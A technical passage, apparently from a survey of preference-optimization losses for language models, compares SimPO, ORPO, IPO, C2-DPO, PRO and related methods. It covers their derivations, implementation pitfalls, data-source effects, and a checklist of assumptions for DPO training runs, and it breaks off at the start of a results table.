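Length normalization mattered more than the margin, and without it SimPO did worse than DPO. Some of that drop may come from scale, because the summed log-probability of a 300-token response is 300 times the average, so a β that suits the average is far too large for the sum. The hyperparameter search for SimPO was also larger, covering two values of β and six of γ, compared with three values of β for DPO. The strongest SimPO model, built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on pairs chosen by a better reward model, reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4 percent on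 AlpacaEval 2. In September 2024 it ranked first in user votes on Chatbot Arena among models under 10 billion parameters.

In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps with the same training data and settings. With Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO scored 43.5 percent and DPO 39.0, and SimPO led by 6.7 and 7.4 points with the two Mistral models. However, the lead was only 0.8 points in Yang and colleagues' tests, and it disappeared in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, where Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned each loss under one protocol.

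SimPO cut training time by about 20 percent and memory use by about 10 percent compared with a standard DPO implementation. DPO can match the memory saving by computing the reference probabilities separately from training.

### What holds the policy in place

SimPO does not assume an optimal policy, so no stated reward defines the policy it should reach, and no term in its loss penalizes distance from the starting model. Meng and colleagues concede that a model could in principle degenerate even with a low loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

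Meng and colleagues credit three things with preventing this: a small learning rate, varied preference data, and the tendency of large models to learn new data without forgetting old knowledge. They trained for one epoch with learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, but they measured it on preferred responses from a held-out set, which may not resemble the trained model's own outputs.

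In a test on a weaker model, SimPO's performance depended heavily on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO overoptimized at every γ they tried, and larger margins made the overoptimization worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did well. The smaller steps keep the policy near its starting point only because training ends before it has moved far.

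Another option is to put an anchor back into the loss without using a KL penalty against a reference policy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* examines a term that keeps the total length-normalized probability of the chosen and rejected responses steady, so that training doesn't move probability away from both.

### ORPO, SLiC and Contrastive Preference Optimization

ORPO, SLiC and Contrastive Preference Optimization also use no reference policy, but they add a supervised term, −log π_θ(y_w|x) or its average per token, which trains the policy to imitate preferred responses rather than to stay close to the starting model.

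Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, argue that supervised fine-tuning needs only a minor penalty on the disfavored style, so a separate preference stage is unnecessary. ORPO converts the average log-probability back into a number between 0 and 1, p = exp(log π_θ(y|x)/|y|), and takes the odds p/(1 − p). Its loss is

−log p_w − λ log σ(log[p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log[p_l/(1 − p_l)]).

For the 10-token and 20-token responses above, p is 0.135 and 0.223, respectively. Their log-odds differ by 0.61, slightly more than the 0.5 difference between their average log-probabilities. The log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1, so ORPO's score has no upper bound, while SimPO's cannot exceed zero.

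Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that p is no longer a real probability after length normalization, so ORPO's odds don't compare writing a response with not writing it. The 10-token response has a true probability of about two in a billion, but its ORPO odds are 0.157. The score is therefore a design choice that isn't derived from reward maximization.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also suspected that the supervised term was redundant, because −log p_w appears when they expand ORPO's comparison. The algebra alone doesn't establish this, because other terms in the expansion offset −log p_w, and both probabilities can fall together without changing the comparison. In their experiments, however, ORPO improved when supervised training became a separate first stage, and when a scale β multiplied the log-odds.

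SLiC compares total log-probabilities with a hinge loss, max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)), which is zero once the gap reaches δ. If judges prefer the 10-token response in the example, the gap is already 10, so the comparison has no effect at δ = 1. If they prefer the 20-token response, its total log-probability must rise by 11 relative to the other's before the loss reaches zero. Contrastive Preference Optimization, a different method from Yang and colleagues' CPO, applies the logistic loss to the same totals. It first did well in machine translation. RRHF, a loss from 2023, applies a hinge to average log-probabilities per token.

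Meng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 Instruct show a pattern in mathematics:

| Loss | Score | Supervised term | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | none | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO | Total log ratio | No | 40.3% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | Average log-probability | No | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| ORPO | Log-odds from the average | Yes | 28.5% | 64.6% |
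| SLiC | Total log-probability | Yes | 26.9% | 66.6% |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | Total log-probability | Yes | 28.9% | 67.4% |
| RRHF | Average log-probability | Yes | 31.3% | 66.1% |

Every loss with a supervised term preserved most of the model's ability in mathematics, while DPO and SimPO lowered its score by about 18 points. The same difference appeared with Llama 3 Base, but not consistently with the Mistral models. The supervised term may protect these skills, as Meng and colleagues suggest for ORPO. But the losses that preserved these skills also improved the chat scores least, so they may have changed the models less overall.

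### A maximum-entropy derivation

Çağatan and Akgün supply an optimality step for SimPO after the fact. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π), where H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)].

The derivation then follows the same steps as DPO's. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α), so the reward equals α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x), and Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting loss is −log σ(α log π_θ(y_w|x) − α log π_θ(y_l|x)). This is DPO with a uniform reference policy, which is also how Gorbatovski and colleagues interpret SimPO.

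The derivation is sound, but the loss it produces has neither length normalization nor a margin. Çağatan and Akgün call both empirical additions. The derivation therefore justifies a loss close to the unnormalized version that scored 11.9 percent in the ablation, not the version that scored 21.5 percent.

Whether length normalization can be derived depends on when it enters. Dividing the reward formula by length after solving for the optimum leaves α log Z(x)/|y|, which cancels only if the two responses are equally long. Dividing the entropy bonus by length before solving works better. The policy then maximizes the average of r(x, y) − (α/|y|) log π(y|x), and at the optimum

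r(x, y) = (α/|y|) · [log π*(y|x) + 1] + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which leaves SimPO's score plus α/|y|. With α = 2 and responses of 200 and 300 tokens, the α/|y| terms differ by about 0.003.

SimPO's margin γ cannot be derived from a reference policy. A reference policy shifts a pair's margin by the difference between two numbers, one for each response. Suppose the data contains the preferences a over b, b over c and a over c. If the shift is γ for the first two pairs, it must be 2γ for the third, so no reference policy gives all three the same margin γ. Çağatan and Akgün nevertheless suggest that γ can stand in for the reference policy, because the reference log ratios stayed in a narrow range while they trained Pythia 1B with DPO. But their plot shows batch averages, which hide differences between pairs, and Yang and colleagues found that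 those differences were large for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The entropy objective also requires large differences in reward. Suppose that 10^100 of the 10^500 possible 100-token responses are sensible. With the plain entropy bonus, the optimal policy produces sensible responses more often than senseless ones only if the reward for a sensible response is at least 921α higher. Preference data rarely contains random token strings, so in SimPO their low probability has to come from the starting model.

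Çağatan and Akgün directly tested the objective implied by SimPO's formula, using reinforcement learning with a learned reward model and a length-normalized entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty was stable, Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all overoptimized. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved, but it did so equally without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting point with any of six bonus sizes, even at lower rates. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts, which pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable. Each setting had only one run, but the results suggest that SimPO's success comes more from fixed data and small steps than from this objective.

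### Differential information

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee et al., 2025) examines when DPO's log ratio is the right score. It divides the target policy by the reference policy and rescales the result to sum to one. In the two-response example, 0.405/0.2 and 0.595/0.8 rescale to 0.73 and 0.27, which is the judges' split. The paper proves that if preferences follow this distribution, up to an exponent β, the only score that recovers the target policy is β times the log ratio, plus a constant. Training with log π as the score gives the first response a probability of 0.73 instead of the target 0.405.

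The premise of this proof for DPO is close to its conclusion, because preferences that follow this distribution are Bradley-Terry preferences whose reward is DPO's implicit reward. The more useful part describes how such data could arise without a judge. The preferred responses come from the reference policy and the rejected ones from a weaker policy, which differs from the reference in the same way that the reference differs from the target. In the example with β = 1, the weaker policy would write response a about 8 percent of the time. The account therefore suits data whose labels record which model wrote each response.

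Won and colleagues include SimPO, SLiC and Contrastive Preference Optimization only because all three are designed to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses. They link an ordering of policies by this gap to their condition on the data, one pair at a time. For a single pair the link always holds, since any two positive gaps are proportional, but the theorem about DPO needs the same exponent for all responses, so their account does not justify SimPO's loss. When the condition holds, it implies that training with a score that omits the reference policy produces the wrong distribution.

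They confirmed this on synthetic data built to meet the condition, where DPO came closer to the target than SimPO, ORPO and SLiC. They also trained Mistral 7B on two real data sets, and the version trained with β times the log ratio scored higher under a separate reward model than the version trained with β log π. The β log π score lacks SimPO's length normalization, so this result is evidence against the maximum-entropy core but not directly against SimPO.

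### A margin for each pair

Jang and colleagues derive a loss similar to SimPO's from a KL-regularized objective. They use the unknown policy that generated the preferred responses as the reference, and reduce the reward by β times the response's log-probability under the policy that generated the rejected ones. Solving for the optimal policy and applying the Bradley-Terry model gives SimPO's unnormalized loss, with γ replaced by a separate margin for each pair. A second network, trained to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, estimates these margins.

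The derivation is valid for IRPO's own loss, but Jang and colleagues add length normalization as an extension. They also match the pairwise margin to SimPO's γ, which fails because, as explained above, a derived margin cannot be the same positive number for every pair. If γ were a crude estimate of the derived margin, the derived margin should do better. But with length normalization, IRPO beat SimPO in only one of four settings on AlpacaEval 2, by 52.3 to 50.7 percent, and trailed it by 2.2 to 4.8 points in the other three. IRPO's advantage is that it has one fewer hyperparameter to tune.

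### Maximum marginal likelihood

Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, relax DPO's assumptions further. Their method, MMPO, drops the explicit reward and the entropy part of the RLHF objective. It scores a response by s = log π_θ(y|x) plus a term computed from the reference policy and rescaled within each batch. The loss is

−log(exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)) − log σ(s_w − s_l).

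The first term raises the probability of both responses, giving more weight to the one with the higher score. Najafi and Fyshe prove this and conclude that the term implicitly optimizes preferences. They add the second term, which resembles DPO's loss, to reinforce the contrast.

Because log σ(s_w − s_l) equals s_w − log(exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)), the two terms of the loss add up to −s_w, and the only part of s_w that depends on the weights is log π_θ(y_w|x). MMPO as published is therefore supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and the rejected ones have no effect on the gradient. In the two-response example, it would learn a probability of 0.73 for a, matching how often a wins.

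Najafi and Fyshe trained models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five epochs. Their main finding was that MMPO's results depended much less on β than those of DPO and SimPO. This is because β appears only in a part of MMPO's loss that training cannot change. They also report that MMPO preserved general abilities better and reached competitive or higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, so imitating the preferred answers was enough to keep up with both baselines in these tests. However, the SimPO baseline may have been weak. Its stated formula has no length normalization, and β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for the normalized loss.

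## Which assumptions hold in a real training run

A standard DPO run trains a fine-tuned model on a file of judged pairs, for one or a few passes, with a small learning rate. The assumption that a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities holds by construction. The assumption that the model can represent every policy nearly always fails, because no real network can. Developers can check the remaining assumptions, which concern the source of the pairs, the fit of the reference policy, the sums in the code and the point where the optimizer stops.

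### Where the pairs come from

If judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data covers every possible response, DPO's tabular optimum doesn't depend on where the responses came from. But real data covers only a few responses per prompt, so their source affects the result. The pairs may come from the reference policy, as in the original DPO procedure; from other models, as in UltraFeedback; or from the policy itself during training.

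Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO learns from a given mix of sources. Let π_w be the distribution of the preferred responses and π_l that of the rejected ones, and suppose that the two are drawn independently. The DPO optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β).

Independence implies Bradley-Terry, with log(π_w/π_l) as the reward, although they say that this result doesn't need Bradley-Terry. The formula is still useful for pairs whose labels record which model wrote the text. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and β = 1, the optimum is π_w, so DPO imitates the preferred responses. With a smaller β, the optimum is further from the reference policy than π_w is. In the two-response example, suppose response a makes up 40 percent of the preferred responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones.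 The optimal probability of a is then 0.4 at β = 1 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1. The formula therefore doesn't support their suggestion that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve.

Their experiments show that this quality matters most. They used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, each with five responses that a reward model had graded from best to worst. They trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, on different combinations and averaged three runs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

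| Preferred / rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the preferred response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9. Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between the responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Widening the gap with the same preferred responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the preferred responses with a nearly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

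Much of the gain may therefore come from imitating good responses. Supervised fine-tuning on only the best UltraFeedback responses reached 35.8 percent, close to the 36.5 percent that DPO reached with the best and worst responses. The rejected responses made more difference on TruthfulQA, where DPO scored 62.2 and fine-tuning scored 57.1, and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where DPO scored 77.4 and fine-tuning scored 74.1.

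Pan and colleagues also kept the preferred responses fixed and sampled the rejected ones from the policy during training. They prove that for small β this is nearly equivalent to supervised fine-tuning with a weak KL penalty. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a policy's own samples, is zero, so the downward pushes on the rejected responses roughly cancel as long as all pairs have similar weights. The two methods also performed similarly in their experiment. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO had a win rate of 37.6 percent and fine-tuning had 35.8 percent. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0 and 18.7 percent.

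Including a small share of responses from the model itself (on-policy data) helped more than using worse rejected responses. When 10 percent of the UltraFeedback data was on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent with high-quality preferred responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 percent with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20 percent gave no further gain. With the high-quality preferred responses, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

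Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, improved the preferred responses in rounds. They trained two versions from the same starting model. The first used the original UltraFeedback pairs. For the second, they sampled new responses from the starting model, and the one a reward model scored highest became the preferred response. They then trained a third version from the second, using preferred responses sampled from the second. The second version beat the first in 52.7 percent of comparisons, the third beat the second in 52.1 percent, and the third beat the first in 58.6 percent. The gains are modest, and the third version also had more training.

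In Kim and colleagues' simplified model, the policy is a normal distribution around a linear prediction. When the prediction is far from the target, choosing the best of K samples makes the loss more sharply curved, which usually speeds up optimization. The drawback is that close to the target, it reduces the curvature by at least a quarter compared with two ordinary samples.

An older argument holds that the pairs should come from the optimal policy itself, because a distribution should be estimated from its own samples. RSO, a 2023 method, is based on this argument, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists its hinge loss as an alternative to DPO's. Since nobody can sample from the optimal policy before training, RSO uses a reward model to filter samples from the reference policy. In the two-response example, it would keep every a and 37 percent of the b's, raising a's share to 0.405,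 exactly the optimum. With β = 0.1, it would keep only one b in 22,000.

In the ideal case, DPO doesn't need samples from the optimal policy. The case for using them is stronger when the network can't fit every preference pair, because training on them makes the network most accurate on responses that a good model would write.

A developer can record who wrote each response and how often each source wins. Testing Bradley-Terry is harder because it requires repeated judgments of at least three responses to the same prompt, which most data sets lack. Pairs built from one reward model's scores can't reveal cycles, because numerical scores always form a consistent ranking.

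### A reference policy that would not write the responses

The reference policy is supposed to be a sensible starting point for the responses in the data, but a model that has never been fine-tuned on similar text may give them very low probabilities. Suppose a 200-token response from another model has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token under the reference policy, while the reference policy's own responses of that length average −0.5. The reference policy is then e^100 times less likely to produce the other model's response than a typical response of its own. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would make the two equally likely only if the other model's response had a reward 10 points higher. At that gap, a judge who follows Bradley-Terry would prefer it 99.995 percent of the time.

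Exactly optimizing the KL-regularized objective therefore rarely teaches a model to write in a very different style. DPO can still learn which of two unfamiliar responses is better, but we can infer little from this about the text the model produces. Kim and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a good response has zero probability under the reference policy and stays at zero after training. A language model never gives a possible token exactly zero probability, so in practice the problem is very small probabilities.

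They also state, as do Pan and colleagues, that a gradient step leaves the probability of a response outside the data unchanged. That isn't true even for a policy with a separate raw score for each response. Suppose responses a, b and c have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and only a and b appear in the data. If a step raises the score of a by 0.5 and lowers that of b by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55. The probability of c rises because all three must add up to one. In a real network, shared weights also change the probability of c.

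In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) varied how well the starting policy fit the data, using a toy problem with a small network, four prompts and ten responses. Each response in the data started with a probability of either 0.12, to imitate the model's own samples, or 0.02, to imitate text from elsewhere. When preferred and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability moved to responses outside the data. Side effects such as this shift were stronger when one or both started at 0.02.

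The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend when no suitable fine-tuned model exists. In *All Knowledge You Need about DPO and its Variants*, Saeidi, Verma and Baral (2024) count this strong reliance on fine-tuning among the limitations of offline methods. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary, since DPO got better results on news articles without it. It also doesn't guarantee a good reference policy, and Jang and colleagues point out that regularizing toward a poor one can worsen the result.

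A simple check for mismatch between the data and the reference policy is to compare the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the data with what it assigns to its own samples for the same prompts. A large difference suggests a mismatch, but the data may still be good, since a better answer may well be one the model would seldom write.

### What the code adds up

DPO's formula sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, whereas supervised fine-tuning normally averages the loss over the tokens in a batch, as Grinsztajn and colleagues note. Developers who move from one stage to the other can easily use the wrong convention.

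In early 2024, a Hugging Face team compared DPO, IPO and KTO using TRL, the company's widely used training library, and IPO did poorly. The team then learned from IPO's developers that TRL's IPO code should have averaged the log-probabilities instead of summing them. After the correction, IPO performed about as well as DPO. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* told readers to install the development version of TRL because of a discrepancy in its IPO code.

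The TRL documentation later described IPO's loss as averaged "as per the paper". But Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that the formula in the IPO paper uses the probability of a whole response. They add that IPO's authors later reported better performance with averages.

Averaging log probabilities over tokens, instead of summing them, changes IPO considerably. With τ = 0.1, the target for the difference between the two log ratios is 5. If the code sums over a 300-token response, raising each token's probability by 1.7 percent reaches the target. If the code averages, the difference must reach 5 per token, or 1,500 in total for two responses of that length. Training will not reach that difference, so nearly every pair keeps receiving a full-strength update. The limit on the margin, the main reason for choosing IPO, then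 has almost no effect unless the developer also raises τ.

Part of IPO's derivation still holds when the log ratio is averaged over tokens. Labels can still replace the unknown winning probabilities because each response contributes a separate term. But the penalty now applies per token, so if two responses win equally often and one is twice as long, the optimum gives the longer one a log ratio twice as large.

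TRL still averages token log-probabilities for IPO and sums them for the default DPO loss. Its *DPO Trainer* page also lists a version of the DPO loss that divides by the number of unmasked tokens, an idea it credits to SimPO.

Truncation also breaks the formula. EasyDeL, another open training library, has separate length limits for prompts and responses in its DPO code. When a limit cuts a response short, the preference label still applies to the full text, but the loss uses only the beginning. In the earlier example with two-token responses, AC has a reward of 2, AD has 0, and both responses that start with B have 1. If the code keeps only the first token and the reference policy writes the responses, A beats B half the time. DPO then leaves the probability of A at 0.5 instead of raising it to 0.607.

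The marker that ends a response also belongs in the sum. Without it, the formula for "Yes" gives the total probability of all responses that begin with "Yes". Across responses, these probabilities can add up to more than one, and the model gets no training signal about when to stop. EasyDeL's code stops special tokens from being added automatically, so the chat template or another step has to add the end marker. Some software uses the same token for padding and for the end of a response, so excluding all padding from the loss may also exclude the end marker.

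Developers can catch several of these errors before training. The policy and the reference policy are identical at the start, so every implicit reward should be zero and the DPO loss should be 0.693 for every pair. A different value means the code treats the two models differently, for example by leaving dropout on in one of them. This test doesn't detect truncation or a missing end marker, because those errors affect both models equally. Developers can find those errors by counting the responses at the length limit and checking the last token in the loss.

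### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 25. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. Raising the preferred response's log-probability by 10 and lowering the rejected one's by 10 would give the same loss. The preferred response becomes 148 times less likely in the first case and 22,000 times more likely in the second.

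Yuan and colleagues explain which of these happens in terms of gradients. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖².

If a model has two weights and the log-probability gradients are g_w = (2, 0) for the preferred response and g_l = (3, 1) for the rejected one, the step has the direction (−1, −1). The preferred response's log-probability changes by −2 units and the rejected one's by −4, so the margin grows while both responses become less likely. In general, the preferred response becomes less likely when the dot product g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². If the dot product exceeds ‖g_l‖² instead, both responses become more likely.

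A policy with a separate score for each response can't behave this way on a single pair, because raising one score and lowering the other always makes the preferred response more likely. Shared weights cause the fall. Yuan and colleagues show that the product is large when two responses share many tokens, especially after the point where they differ. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages, with the correct label as the preferred response and the opposite label as the rejected one. The preferred response became more likely only when both responses were a single token. When the same words followed each label, its probability fell, and longer endings made it fall further. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for shared words were closely aligned.

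Yuan and colleagues found that training Mistral 7B with DPO on Reddit summaries lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO and the averaged version of IPO lowered both average log-probabilities. Losses with an added term for the preferred response, such as SLiC and Contrastive Preference Optimization, raised its probability. Hugging Face now says that DPO typically widens the margin between the two responses by suppressing the rejected one.

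Training on one pair can also affect others. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, and so did a response with a similar meaning. When they took a step on a whole data set, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this drop to interference between the updates for responses with related meanings.

Yan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They calculate that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient for that probability becomes very large while the gradient for the preferred response's probability vanishes. This imbalance comes from taking gradients with respect to probabilities. The two gradients with respect to log-probabilities are always equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows. In their toy experiment, the probabilities of preferred responses first rise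 and then fall, but the calculation doesn't explain this without the shared weights.

Training can correctly lower the probability of a preferred response. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. The RLHF optimum gives them probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the data compares the first response with the third, the first is preferred, but both should fall from 0.33 because the second is better. Yuan and colleagues accept that the right direction is unclear when the pairs come from a model still in training. A fall is more worrying when the preferred responses come from experts or a much stronger model, because training is then meant to make such responses more likely.

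### C2-DPO and Proximalized Preference Optimization

In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trace the fall to the missing penalty on responses outside the data. Pipano and colleagues later extended this argument to other divergences. Asadi and colleagues argue that standard RLHF isn't susceptible to such a fall, but the case with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 shows that RLHF's optimum can also lower the probabilities of both responses. They also found that a larger β kept Zephyr-7B closer to the reference policy on newly sampled text. DPO therefore restrains the policy outside the data in practice, although its loss contains no term for this.

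C2-DPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss. Its logarithmic version is

λ · (log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] + log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])².

The penalty is zero when the preferred response gains as much log-probability as the rejected one loses. For the changes of −5 and −25 above, the sum is −30. With the paper's λ of 0.0002, the penalty is 0.18, and its gradient pushes both log-probabilities up with a size of 0.012. DPO's own gradient is about the same size there when β = 0.1, so the penalty doubles the upward push on the preferred response and nearly cancels the downward push on the rejected one. A second version of C2-DPO keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant instead of the sum of their logarithms.

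Both versions suit data with one pair per prompt. If a prompt has three responses and the data compares every pair, exact constraints on all the pairs would allow only the reference policy, because keeping π(a) + π(b), π(a) + π(c) and π(b) + π(c) constant fixes all three probabilities. A soft penalty lets the probabilities change, but it still discourages the changes needed to fit the preferences.

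In the main test, Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback with ten random seeds and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the answers to 200 prompts. They tested four versions of C2-DPO, using two forms of penalty for each of two constraints, and used the same λ for all four without tuning it for each. All four beat DPO, and the logarithmic constraint did best. C2-DPO also had better MT-Bench results than DPO, Cal-DPO, DPOP and SPPO, which trains each response toward a fixed target. It also beat DPO with a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model and with GPT-J on Reddit summaries.

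*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into two parts. The first uses the judgments to raise or lower each response's probability separately, according to how often it wins. The second does not depend on the judgments and penalizes differences between the implicit rewards of two responses. If the second part includes all possible responses, the loss determines every response's probability. Ordinary DPO computes the second part only for pairs in the data, so changing both log ratios in a pair by the same amount does not change the loss.

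The PRO method restores the missing comparisons by treating all responses outside the data as one bundle. The bundle's probability is one minus the total probability of the responses in the data, so computing it requires no extra sampling. The pairwise version works like DPO with added judgments that every response in the data ties with the bundle.

For long responses, the bundle has a probability of almost exactly one before and after training, so its implicit reward stays near zero. A tie between a response and the bundle therefore pulls the response back toward its reference probability. With one judgment, β = 0.1, and half of the total weight on the bundle, the loss is smallest when the preferred response's log-probability has risen by about 5.3 and the rejected one's has fallen by the same amount. Under DPO, the margin for the same judgment would have no limit.

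PRO gets this definite answer by assuming ties that no judge reported. If much better responses exist outside the data, the preferred response's probability should fall, but PRO still raises it.

Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue data. During DPO training, responses became much longer and the win rate dropped, while both stayed steady with PRO. KTO's average response length also rose, from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.64 percent, although KTO doesn't use a margin between two responses. Growing length therefore isn't specific to losses based on a margin. The team then trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over several values of β:

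| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.69% | 4.87 | 2.40 | 51.54 |
| DPO | 18.36% | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 |
| KTO | 17.39% | 5.98 | 25.69 | 55.38 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21% | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 |
| PRO, single labels | 20.46% | 6.06 | 30.13 | 59.81 |

PRO's advantage over DPO is largest on IFEval, but DPO remains slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions. With single labels, PRO also worked after the team discarded 99 percent of the good responses in the dialogue data, but only with careful tuning of the strength of the loss's second part. Its win rate was 5.57 percent at the original strength, 57.21 percent at seven times that strength, and 52.02 percent at ten times. KTO reached 22.56 percent at its original β, and raising β didn't fix the low win rate for either method.

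### A checklist for a training run

Developers should track the two log-probabilities separately, because the margin alone doesn't show whether both are falling. They can test the choice model and the optimizer together on held-out pairs. When the formula gives a response a 73 percent chance of winning, that response should win about 73 percent of the time. If it wins less often, the policy is overconfident, which is common after long training on one-sided labels. If it wins more often, training may have stopped early.

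| Assumption | Usual status | Symptom when it fails | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairs cover what the policy will write | Fails for most prompts | Good loss, poor new samples | Record each response's source; judge fresh samples |
| IPO's pairs are independent draws from one distribution | Fails for best-against-worst pairs | The optimum no longer reflects average winning probability | Read how the data set forms its pairs |
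| Judgments follow Bradley-Terry | Rarely testable | Cycles; wrong predicted win rates | Repeat judgments on three or more responses |
| The reference policy could plausibly write the responses | Holds after fine-tuning on similar text | Very low log-probabilities; little change in style | Compare log-probability per token with the model's own samples |
| The code scores the complete response | Depends on length limits and templates | Answers that run on; lost differences near the end | Count cut responses; inspect the last scored token |
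| β or τ matches the use of sums or averages | Depends on the library and its version | Margins far from the intended scale | Read the loss code; recompute one pair by hand |
| Policy and reference start out identical | Usually holds | Initial DPO loss other than 0.693 | Compute the loss before the first step |
| The network can represent the optimal policy | Fails | Results change with the mix of pairs | Retrain with different proportions of pairs |
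| KTO's reference point approximates the KL divergence | Rough with few examples per step | Results change with batch size | Compare with an estimate from fresh samples |
| Training reaches the minimum of the loss | Fails in short runs | Predicted win rates too close to 50 percent | Compare predicted and actual win rates on held-out pairs |
| A larger margin makes the preferred response more likely | Often fails with DPO | Both log-probabilities fall | Plot each log-probability separately |

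## What head-to-head comparisons of the losses show

Developers of a new preference loss usually test it against DPO on their own data and settings, and usually find that it scores higher. When the data, starting model and tuning effort are nearly equal, most of these leads shrink to a point or two. In the most careful comparison so far, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger gap between losses that compare two responses and losses that grade each response separately.

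### Eight losses on one footing

ORPO and its relative ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) include a supervised term in the loss and have no β, whereas DPO starts from a fine-tuned model and has a β. To make the comparison fair, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved supervised training into a separate first stage for every loss and multiplied the ORPO and ASFT scores by a β.

On Llama 3.1 8B, adding a separate supervised fine-tuning stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8 to 24.1 percent, slightly above DPO's 23.4. ASFT's win rate rose only from 14.5 to 16.4 percent. In a second setup, tuning β added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. ORPO's original deficit against DPO therefore came from its training procedure rather than its log-odds score.

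For the main comparison, the team fine-tuned Llama models on UltraChat, a set of dialogues, and then trained them on UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, mostly with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result. They also trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The table's Llama columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and its Qwen columns show average accuracy on six mathematics tests, all in percent.

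| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | none | 5.02 | 10.27 | 22.16 | 23.99 |
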